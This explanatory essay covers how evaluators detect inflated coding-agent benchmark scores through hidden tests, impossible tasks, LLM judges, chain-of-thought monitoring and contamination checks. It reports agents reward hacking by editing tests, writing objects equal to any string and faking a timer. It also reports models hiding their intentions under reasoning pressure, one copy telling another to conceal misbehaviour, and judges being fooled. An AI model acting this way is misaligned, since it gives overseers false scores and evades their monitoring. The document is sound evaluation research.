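### Is the old benchmark still worth running?

SWE-bench Verified may still be worth keeping because it costs less to run, allows comparisons over time and can still measure weaker models. In Vals AI's runs of it, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.05 per task, compared with $21.63 per task on DeepSWE. Vals AI also has results for 88 combinations of model and harness, nearly all using the same simple harness, with scores from 7.8% to 97.0%. No newer test has such a long record, and most of those models score far below any plausible ceiling.

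SWE-bench Verified has over four times as many tasks as DeepSWE, which reduces the saving from using it. A full run of Fable 5 costs about $1,000 on SWE-bench Verified and $2,400 on DeepSWE, while a full run of GPT-5.5 costs about $680 and $820. Keeping scores comparable over time also takes work. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so its main graph now leaves out earlier results.

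The argument about weaker models is better, but it holds for fewer models than the range of scores suggests. This table compares Vals AI's results with Datacurve's for the eight models on Datacurve's June list. Both used the same basic harness, though not always the same reasoning settings.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 59% |
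| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.8% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 78.2% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.4% | 30% |

The last five models are within 1.4 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, less than one standard error, but range from 12% to 52% on DeepSWE. The two tests also rank Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in opposite order. Some of these differences arise because DeepSWE requires long pieces of work, while SWE-bench Verified mostly requires short repairs. The five models may be equally good at short repairs, but a developer who wants an agent for longer work would learn almost nothing from their SWE-bench Verified scores, even though those scores are nearly 20 points below the top.

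The old benchmark still clearly separates models further down the list. GPT OSS 120B scores 33.6%, Mistral Large 3 scores 41.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 54.4%. A team improving an agent built on one of these models could use the benchmark for cheap early comparisons, as long as it confirmed the gains on tasks the model had not seen in training.

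## How can evaluators detect that a score came from an exploit?

An agent that honestly solves 80% of its tasks can get the same score as one that solves 50% and cheats on another 30%. To tell them apart, evaluators need evidence besides the score, such as results on hidden tests or a record of the agent's actions.

### Hidden tests

Evaluators can keep some of each task's tests from the agent and compare its visible and hidden results. Suppose again that an agent truly solves a share $c$ of its tasks and passes a share $h$ of the rest by an exploit. If the exploit also passes the hidden tests on a share $g$ of the rest, the gap between the two scores is

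$$[c+(1-c)h]-[c+(1-c)g]=(1-c)(h-g).$$

With $c=0.5$, $h=0.6$ and $g=0$, the agent scores 80% on the visible tests and 50% on the hidden ones, so the 30-point gap equals the full amount by which the exploit inflates the visible score. A program that looks up stored answers, like the fake compiler in SpecBench, produces this kind of gap. But an exploit that makes the testing program report every test as passed also works on hidden tests if they run in the same environment. Then $g=h$ and the gap is zero, even though both scores are inflated.

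*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with human review. The researchers gave three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, as the hidden tests.

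Of the 462 submissions, 14 passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Reviewers classified seven of these as reward hacks and three as heuristics, meaning shortcuts that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test.

Hidden tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues had picked the hidden tests at random from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets left the same cases untested. SpecBench's hidden tests, which check combinations of features, are better at exposing shallow solutions, but honest, incomplete programs fail them too, so a large gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't by itself prove that an agent cheated.

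### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the task's instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests of existing tasks in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces a correct expected value with a wrong one, so a function that should return 2 has to return 3. A *conflicting* change keeps the correct test and adds another that expects a different result from the same input.

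The altered tests could be faulty, so for the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the original human fix and an empty patch against them and removed any task that either one passed. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. They also made 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench but couldn't check them this way because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were not to change any, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. One conflicting task required a value to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed another by counting the tests' calls to a function and returning a different answer on the second call.

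In the formula $S=c+(1-c)h$, an impossible task has $c=0$, so the pass rate measures $h$ directly. Suppose an evaluator mixes such tasks into a benchmark, and an agent passes 80% of the ordinary tasks and 60% of the impossible ones. If it exploits the ordinary tasks it can't solve at the same rate, the share it truly solves is

$$c=\frac{S-h}{1-h}=\frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6}=0.5.$$

That condition may not hold. In *ImpossibleBench*, agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, possibly because even cheating on a hard task requires understanding a lot of code. Thaman, however, found that models cheated more as solvable tasks became harder.

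The rates also depend on the instructions. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% when the researchers asked it to pass all the tests and 1% when they told it to stop and report any flawed test. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 abandon the task and call for a person reduced its rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Impossible tasks therefore measure how readily an agent cheats in a particular setup. They can't show whether a score on ordinary tasks is inflated. Passing an impossible task is also not always objectionable. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the cheating agents had corrected a wrong test, which the instructions forbade but a user would arguably want.

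### Closing the route and running again

Evaluators who suspect that agents are looking up answers can block the source and repeat the test, as Cursor did in Jain's account. The change in score shows how much the lookups had raised it, and nobody has to decide which searches counted as cheating. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the evaluation company Scale AI found that models' performance fell by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks it was using.

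Rerunning a test with an exploit blocked is less reliable if agents can still get the answers another way. CAIS replaces the project history in SWE-bench Pro with a single entry and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks five GitHub addresses, but warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive. Agents would still have access to the package registries and web archives that Poolside's agents used, and blocking access can't remove a fix that the model remembers from training. A rerun is more convincing when a different intervention gives the same result, as blocking the web and forbidding lookups did in Ludwig and colleagues' experiment.

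### Edited files and sudden jumps

A program can check whether the agent changed or deleted any test files. This takes little compute, and the agent's explanations can't affect the result. But in *EvilGenie*, nearly everything the check found was harmless. Gemini CLI deleted the testing script at least five times, always after solving the problem correctly, apparently because it had learned in training to tidy up. It also once edited the script in a way that removed the time limit. The reviewers classed this as reward hacking, although the solution to that problem was correct.

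Checking for edited test files catches more of the cheating by some models than by others. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests made up at least 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also used three other methods, each more than 14% of the time, so a file check would have missed at least two-fifths of their cheating. Where possible, it is simpler to restore the original tests before scoring, as the SWE-bench harness does.

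An unusual score can also reveal an exploit. Adams and colleagues became suspicious of Laguna M.1's jump from 44% to 64% on SWE-Bench Pro because other benchmarks didn't show it. A real improvement in software repair should also have raised the scores on similar tests. Luck could not explain the jump either, since it is about eight times its standard error on the 731 public tasks.

This method misses exploits that spread slowly during training or add only a few points. It also fails when the comparison benchmarks share the flaw, as happened with the project histories in several benchmarks related to SWE-bench. A jump on one benchmark can also be genuine if developers improved a skill that only that benchmark tests. Nobody seems to have measured how often such jumps turn out to be exploits, so a jump is best treated as a reason to read the trajectories.

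### Language models as judges

Most teams can't read thousands of trajectories, so they often use an LLM judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues tested LLM judges on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. The judges read the problem and the agent's final program, but not the trajectory. Human reviewers had classed 12 of the submissions as reward hacks. GPT-5 caught ten of the 12 and wrongly flagged three honest submissions.

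Both misses and two of the false alarms came from nine ambiguous problems, where the tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers. On the other problems, GPT-5 missed nothing and raised one false alarm. The researchers concluded that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests add little. They recommend hidden tests as a cheap first filter but left them out of a broader comparison of ten models.

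The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Only about four of the 12 hacks came from the clear problems. People reviewed only 27 submissions in full, nearly all because some detector had flagged them, and spot-checked some of the rest. The study probably counted a hack as honest if no detector flagged it.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) reports much worse results. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 trajectories, 268 with reward hacks and 249 without. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and let them emerge gradually. It also wrote honest trajectories that take some thought to recognise as honest. Three software engineers then checked all the trajectories for realism and correct labels.

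The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The paper describes the second figure as the share of hacks detected, but it defines the rate as a *macro F1 score*, which is the average of one score for recognising hacks and another for recognising honest work. Each score penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On TRACE's mix of trajectories, flipping a coin would score about 50%. A judge that never raised a false alarm would score 45% if it caught about an eighth of the hacks and 63% if it caught about a third.

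When Claude Opus 4.5 judged trajectories one at a time, it never flagged an honest one but missed most of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 points when it read them in groups of ten. A choice that looks reasonable in one trajectory can look odd beside nine others, so developers who already run many attempts at each task could show them to the judge together.

The two studies differ mainly in how hard the hacks were to recognise. Most hacks in *EvilGenie* were blatant, such as a short program containing the expected outputs, and the judge's instructions listed the common tricks. TRACE's trajectories average 26 turns. Its 54 types of hack include padding code with comments and making it needlessly complex, which many programmers would call bad work rather than cheating. TRACE's judges didn't see the list of types. They did fairly well on mechanical tricks like editing tests and badly on hacks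 that depended on the purpose of the work.

*ImpossibleBench* supports this explanation because it used the same judges on simple and complex tasks. The table compares the results with those from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that METR (2025) labelled to test its own judges.

| Test | Hacks the judge had to find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | 12, in short contest programs | GPT-5 caught 83%, with 1% false alarms |
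| ImpossibleBench, contest tasks | 193 | Claude judges caught 86–89% |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench tasks | 2,371 | Claude judges caught 42–65% |
| MALT | About 100, in software and research tasks | Best judge caught 87%, with 5% false alarms |
| TRACE | 268, deliberately subtle | GPT-5.2 scored a macro F1 of 45% alone, 63% in groups |

MALT's result shows that judges can also work on long, realistic tasks. But METR found many of the hacks in MALT by looking for anomalous scores or searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", so the collection probably overrepresents obvious hacks.

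Judges sometimes miss obvious hacks too. In one MALT run, an agent that was supposed to speed up a program replaced the clock function so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the actual time. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

A plausible excuse can also fool a judge. On one impossible task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make Django stop relying on outdated database settings, but the test had been altered to pass only if the outdated setting took priority. The agent passed the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", and Claude Opus 4, the judge, accepted the explanation. Deshpande and colleagues saw judges clear a trajectory because the user had accepted the work or because the agent had been open about its shortcut.

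Adding more judge models may not help much, because a majority vote can remove random errors but not mistakes that the models share. The three best judges on TRACE gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time, about as often as a single judge agreed with itself on a second run.

### What a flag is worth

A judge with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. At those rates, it would catch 15 of the 18 hacks but also flag about 35 of the 771 honest runs, so only 15 of its roughly 50 flags would be correct.

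In general, if a share $b$ of runs are hacks, and the judge flags a share $r$ of the hacks and a share $f$ of the honest runs, the probability that a flagged run is a hack is

$$\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}.$$

The table uses $r=0.833$, with METR's false alarm rate of 4.6% and the 1% from *EvilGenie*.

| Runs that are hacks | Flags that are correct, with 4.6% false alarms | Flags that are correct, with 1% false alarms | Unflagged runs that are hacks, with 4.6% false alarms |
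|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 11% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 2.3% | 30% | 66% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 67% | 90% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 14.9% |

When hacks are rare, a flag is weak evidence of a hack, but a person can read 50 flagged runs far more quickly than all 789. METR estimated that its researchers could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% in a typical evaluation. When hacks are common, nearly every flag is correct, and the bigger danger is trusting the runs the judge didn't flag.

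The share of flagged runs is also a poor estimate of how often agents cheat. In the METR example, the judge would flag 6.4% of the runs, almost three times the true rate. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. If $F$ is the share of flagged runs, the estimated share of hacks is

$$b=\frac{F-f}{r-f}=\frac{0.064-0.046}{0.833-0.046}\approx 0.023.$$

This correction is unreliable when hacks are rare. If the false alarm rate were 5.6%, one percentage point higher, the same flags would imply that only 1% of runs were hacks. The miss rate is also uncertain. METR's 16.7% is three misses out of 18, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 41%. The identical figure in *EvilGenie* is two misses out of 12.

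False alarms also lower scores if evaluators automatically count flagged runs as failures. At a false alarm rate of 4.6%, an agent that solves half its tasks without exploits would lose about 2.3 points. That could change the ranking if the leaders are two or three points apart and the judge flags one agent's style more often than another's.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act, and it sometimes contains a plain statement of intent. Rogero reproduces passages that OpenAI's Baker and colleagues published in March 2025. In them, a model in training notices that the tests only check a return value, plans to skip the real work, and ends with "Let's hack." Baker and colleagues found that a judge reading such reasoning can help detect reward hacking.

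An admission like this is useful because the same code might otherwise look like an honest mistake. But models that cheat don't always write one. Rogero reports that 72% of reward hacking episodes in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit rationale, so a search for admissions would miss the other 28%. Many of the rationales also presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

A model's reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to carry out the exploit. METR (2025) gave models clues to the answers of difficult questions. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated judge could almost always tell from the text that it had used it. On MALT, however, hiding the reasoning from the judge made little difference to how well it detected reward hacking. METR suggests this is because a hack usually appears in the agent's code anyway. The comparison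 is weak, though, because only a few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning.

A model's written reasoning becomes less trustworthy if developers train against it. Baker and colleagues also found that when the judge's verdict on the reasoning became part of the reward, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep hacking.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

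If the signs in the solutions tracked the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem more than half solved. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Even at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning remained useful evidence, though weaker than before.

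### When the detector becomes a target

A judge that feeds into the reward becomes another static evaluator, and the agent can learn to exploit it, whether the judge reads code or reasoning. Suppose an exploit scores 1 if the judge misses it and 0 if the judge catches it. If the judge misses a share $m$ of exploits, an exploit scores $m$ on average. An honest attempt scores $q$ on average, where $q$ is the agent's chance of solving the task, so the exploit scores higher whenever $m>q$. With METR's miss rate of one in six, the exploit scores higher on every task the agent would solve honestly less than a sixth of the time.

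The judge's miss rate also rises during training. Suppose 95% of an agent's exploits are crude ones that the judge catches 90% of the time, and 5% are subtle ones that it catches 10% of the time. At first the judge catches 86% of all exploits. If a missed exploit gets a reward of 1 and a caught one gets 0, subtle exploits average 0.9 and crude ones 0.1, so training favours the subtle ones. If they replace the crude ones completely, the judge catches only 10% of exploits, though it hasn't changed. Error rates measured on the original agent therefore don't carry over to the trained one.

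The same thing can happen without a formal penalty. A team that keeps adjusting its agent until the judge stops flagging it is also selecting for exploits the judge can't detect. Using a flag to find and repair the flaw in the harness is safer, because the repair removes the exploit whether or not the agent mentions it. Developers can also reserve one detector for checking the result, without using it in training or to choose between versions.

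METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open and frequent misbehaviour a good sign about some of OpenAI's practices, including the decision not to train against the chain of thought. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such problems, because they could have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI had reported, a model had already told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

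## How can evaluators detect that an honest score no longer reflects the capability?

Contamination and overfitting can inflate a score even when the agent breaks no rule. The trajectory then looks like an ordinary repair, so evaluators need evidence from outside the run.

### What a score is evidence for

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test score supports a claim about the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers can't observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's high score is weak evidence of how well it handles awkward ones.

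Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even by the reviewers' generous standard. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 38.2% of the papers, the benchmark reused material from older benchmarks or human exams, which models may already have seen. These percentages are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

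### New tasks made to the same recipe

The most direct check is to build a new test the same way as the old one and see whether the score holds. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled images on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They took new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

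They divided the drop into three parts. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ the larger pools of images that each set represents. A model's accuracy $A$ then falls by

$$A_S-A_{S'}=\underbrace{(A_S-A_D)}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(A_D-A_{D'})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{(A_{D'}-A_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance explains at most about one point of the drop in accuracy. Later models tended to lose less than earlier ones, although overfitting should have hurt them most because researchers had tuned them against the old test for longest. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly using only the easiest new images. Apparently the new tests were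 just harder, and years of reuse had not invalidated the old ones.

The better models' smaller accuracy drops are weaker evidence against overfitting than the stable ranking, because a model with near-perfect accuracy starts with few errors. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while a much weaker model's rate didn't quite double, from 14.4% to 26.9%. That difference could reflect some overfitting.

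Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic problems. They made sure that the new problems were no harder than the old ones. When other people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

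Some models, including nearly all in the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The leading models showed almost no drop, perhaps because they could do the arithmetic without remembering the answers. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

Evaluators can check how much of an improving agent's gain carries over to new tasks. Suppose version A scores 60% on the old test and 52% on new tasks, while the later version B scores 75% and 54%. A's 8-point drop suggests that the new tasks are harder. B dropped 21 points, 13 more than A, so about 13 points of its 15-point gain did not carry over. With 400 tasks in each set, the standard error of that 13-point figure is just under 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

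Evaluators may have to repeat such checks as agents improve. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Siegel and Narayanan (2026) re-examined CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results by running the original code. They found threats to its validity that would have been hard to anticipate with weaker agents. They corrected the benchmark and added a separate set of tasks of a different kind.

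### Small changes to familiar tasks

Writing new tasks is expensive, so evaluators often alter old ones. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) reworded each task in a benchmark for chip-design code four times. CodeV, a model specially trained for this work, did 9.6% worse on the reworded tasks, which suggests that it had overfitted to the original descriptions. But a Llama model did up to 6.1% better. Wording alone can evidently move a score by several points in either direction, so a small drop is not enough to show overfitting.

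A stronger test changes what the task requires, so that a remembered solution is wrong. MaxxBench alters 89 DeepSWE tasks this way, whose solutions have been public since May 2026. The changes are often small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%.

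The paper suggests that both models may have overfitted to the benchmark, which is plausible because a rule about filenames shouldn't make a programming task much harder. But slightly harder tasks would also produce two similar drops, as with ImageNet. MaxxBench would be more convincing if people or older models had attempted both versions, as in GSM1k.

The evidence of memorisation is better when a model follows a rule it was never given. Schaeffer and Räuker, whose work the paper summarises, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23.3% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the researchers edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the old one.

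*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated part of this work on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3 did so on 1. When researchers prompted the models to list their instructions, the counts rose to 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3. On a task to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though this example is not conclusive by itself because textbooks give conventional ranges for choir voices. The counts also depend on an automatic judge, but the same judge assessed both models, so the large difference between them is hard to dismiss.

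### Can a test prove that a model saw the answers?

Many contamination tests look for text to which a model assigns a suspiciously high probability. Companies with closed models usually don't reveal those probabilities. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test for software-repair benchmarks that needs only the model's written output and each project's public history.

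Its first stage asks whether the model trained on a project at all. The researchers choose snippets of code that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. They give the model the start of each snippet and count how often it produces the exact continuation. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability $P_0$, the chance of getting at least $k$ hits in $n$ attempts is

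$$p=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}P_0^{\,i}(1-P_0)^{n-i}.$$

If an unexposed model would guess correctly 10% of the time ($P_0=0.1$), seven hits in 20 attempts give $p\approx 0.002$, which is strong evidence that the tested model has seen the project. If $P_0$ is 0.2, the same seven hits give $p\approx 0.09$, which is weak evidence, so evaluators need to know $P_0$ to interpret the result. The formula also assumes that the hits are independent, which is only roughly true of snippets from the same project.

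The second stage checks whether the human fix was still in the project's code at the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data ends. If so, the model probably trained on the fix. Wu and colleagues tried the method on three open models whose training data is known. The method rated a contaminated task as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time.

Removing the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered the success rates of the top ten submissions by more than a fifth on tasks that take a person one to four hours. The benchmark has at most 45 tasks of that length, so few can have remained. The loss from removing contaminated tasks shrank from about 40% for 2023 submissions to 5% for 2025 submissions. Like the GSM1k results, this suggests that stronger models depend less on answers they have seen.

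The clearest proof that a model has seen a test is that it can recite it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order, with their standard solutions and the misspelling "examble". The model could not have deduced the order of the problems or the misspelling from the prompt. In all, it recited 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, with the answers.

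The paper then recalculated the scores over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This penalty understates ability, as subtracting every fix that IQuest-Coder-V1 copied would have. The paper's figures imply that ERNIE solved all six HumanEval problems that it didn't recite. On GSM8K, it answered about 86% of the unrecited questions correctly, compared with 92% of the recited ones. But it may have memorised questions that it didn't recite, so even the 86% could be inflated.

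Contamination tests can prove that a model saw a benchmark, but not how many points it gained as a result. A negative result proves even less, because the tests can miss a single remembered name like `edit_only`. Evaluators can also compare how well a model recalls the benchmark with how well it recalls similar material from elsewhere. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a study that did this and found that leading models reproduced SWE-bench's human-written fixes far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark.

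### Tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training ended. LiveCodeBench was designed to test models on such tasks, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that DeepSeek and GPT-4o models did worse on contest problems published after their training cutoffs.

Comparing models with different training cutoffs can help show whether scores fall on newer problems because those problems are harder. Suppose model A's training data ends in January and model B's in June, and both solve 60% of last year's problems. If A solves 45% of the problems from February to May and B solves 58%, the problems may have become harder for A, or B may have seen them in training. If both solve 45% of the problems published after June, B's earlier advantage probably came from its training data. A change in difficulty would affect both models at the same time, whereas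 contamination affects each model's scores only on problems published before its cutoff.

Someone has to keep supplying new tasks. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, LiveCodeBench Pro's last public set covers July to September 2025, so it can't provide uncontaminated tasks for models trained later. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add repair tasks from real projects. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that having people repeatedly build and check such tasks is too expensive, while the quality of automatically collected tasks is hard to ensure.

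New tasks rule out memorised answers but not every kind of overfitting. For example, an agent tuned to one style of contest problem will do equally well on new problems in that style.

### Other tests of the same skill

Evaluators can also check whether a gain carries over to a different test of the same skill, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain carried over from SWE-bench to Polyglot. A recent example is SWE-2, a model that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained from Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). The table adds both models' scores on a later benchmark from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026).

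| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 | 91.4% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 | 67.4% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 | 50.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 | 55.8% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 | Not listed |

SWE-2 scores about as high as Fable 5.1 on the first three benchmarks but solves only half as many tasks on Terminal-Bench 4. This gap is weak evidence that Cognition overfitted SWE-2 to the older tests, because SWE-2 gained about as much over Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench 4 as on the other benchmarks. Each gain is small enough to be partly luck, but five similar gains are good evidence that the extra training produced a real improvement. Kimi K3 is even further behind Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4, so the cause of the gap was already present in Kimi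 K3.

Improvement on two tests of the same skill doesn't prove that an agent improved at that skill in particular. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", often agreed no better than benchmarks with different labels. For some benchmarks, agreement came more from a shared format than from a shared label. They tested only single-turn tasks, so the pattern may differ for agents. Still, the second benchmark should differ from the first in format as well as content, and it helps to include a test of an unrelated skill. If the score on the unrelated test rises just as much, the agent has probably improved in general.

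### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

These checks all compare one test with another, and both tests may miss the same problems. METR instead asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 points lower than with the automatic grader. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some fell short only on style, but others failed to fix the reported problem or broke other parts of the code.

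The adjustment is uncertain because 47 fixes are too few to estimate the 68% rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score for the model with a 34% acceptance rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected patch. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

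If the gap between scores based on tests and scores based on maintainers' decisions were constant, the benchmark would overstate how useful agents are but still track their improvement. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore strong evidence that the test scores were too high, but weak evidence that they were rising too fast. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it doesn't cover the later scores above 90%.

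Asking maintainers is too slow for an improvement loop that produces a new agent every few hours. Cognition's FrontierCode, launched in June (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*), has maintainers write down their standards in advance. For version 2.0, released in October, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any *blocking* criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for quality. Some criteria test thoroughness. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

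The best model in Cognition's own results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a best score of 49.1%, by Fable 5.2. A patch that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points for quality, so the share of Fable 5.2's patches that meet them all could be higher than 49.1%. The score is therefore not necessarily the share that a maintainer would accept.

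These scores are far below the best model's 97% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the grading is stricter and partly because the tasks are larger. The standard solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 89% more lines of code than even those in version 1.1. *Make Benchmarks Live Again* warns that harder tasks can shift what a benchmark measures. Grading the same patches with both ordinary tests and the maintainers' criteria, as METR did with real reviews, would give a cleaner comparison.

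Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the earlier version "Not enough info". It is somewhat reassuring that Cognition's own model, SWE-2, ranked third of eight on version 1.1 and only sixth on version 2.0. But written criteria are still a proxy for a maintainer's judgement, and a developer can tune an agent to satisfy them.

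### Taking a rising score through the checks

Suppose a new version of an agent scores higher than the old one, and the evaluators have ruled out exploits and luck. They can then run both versions through the following checks, starting with the cheaper ones:

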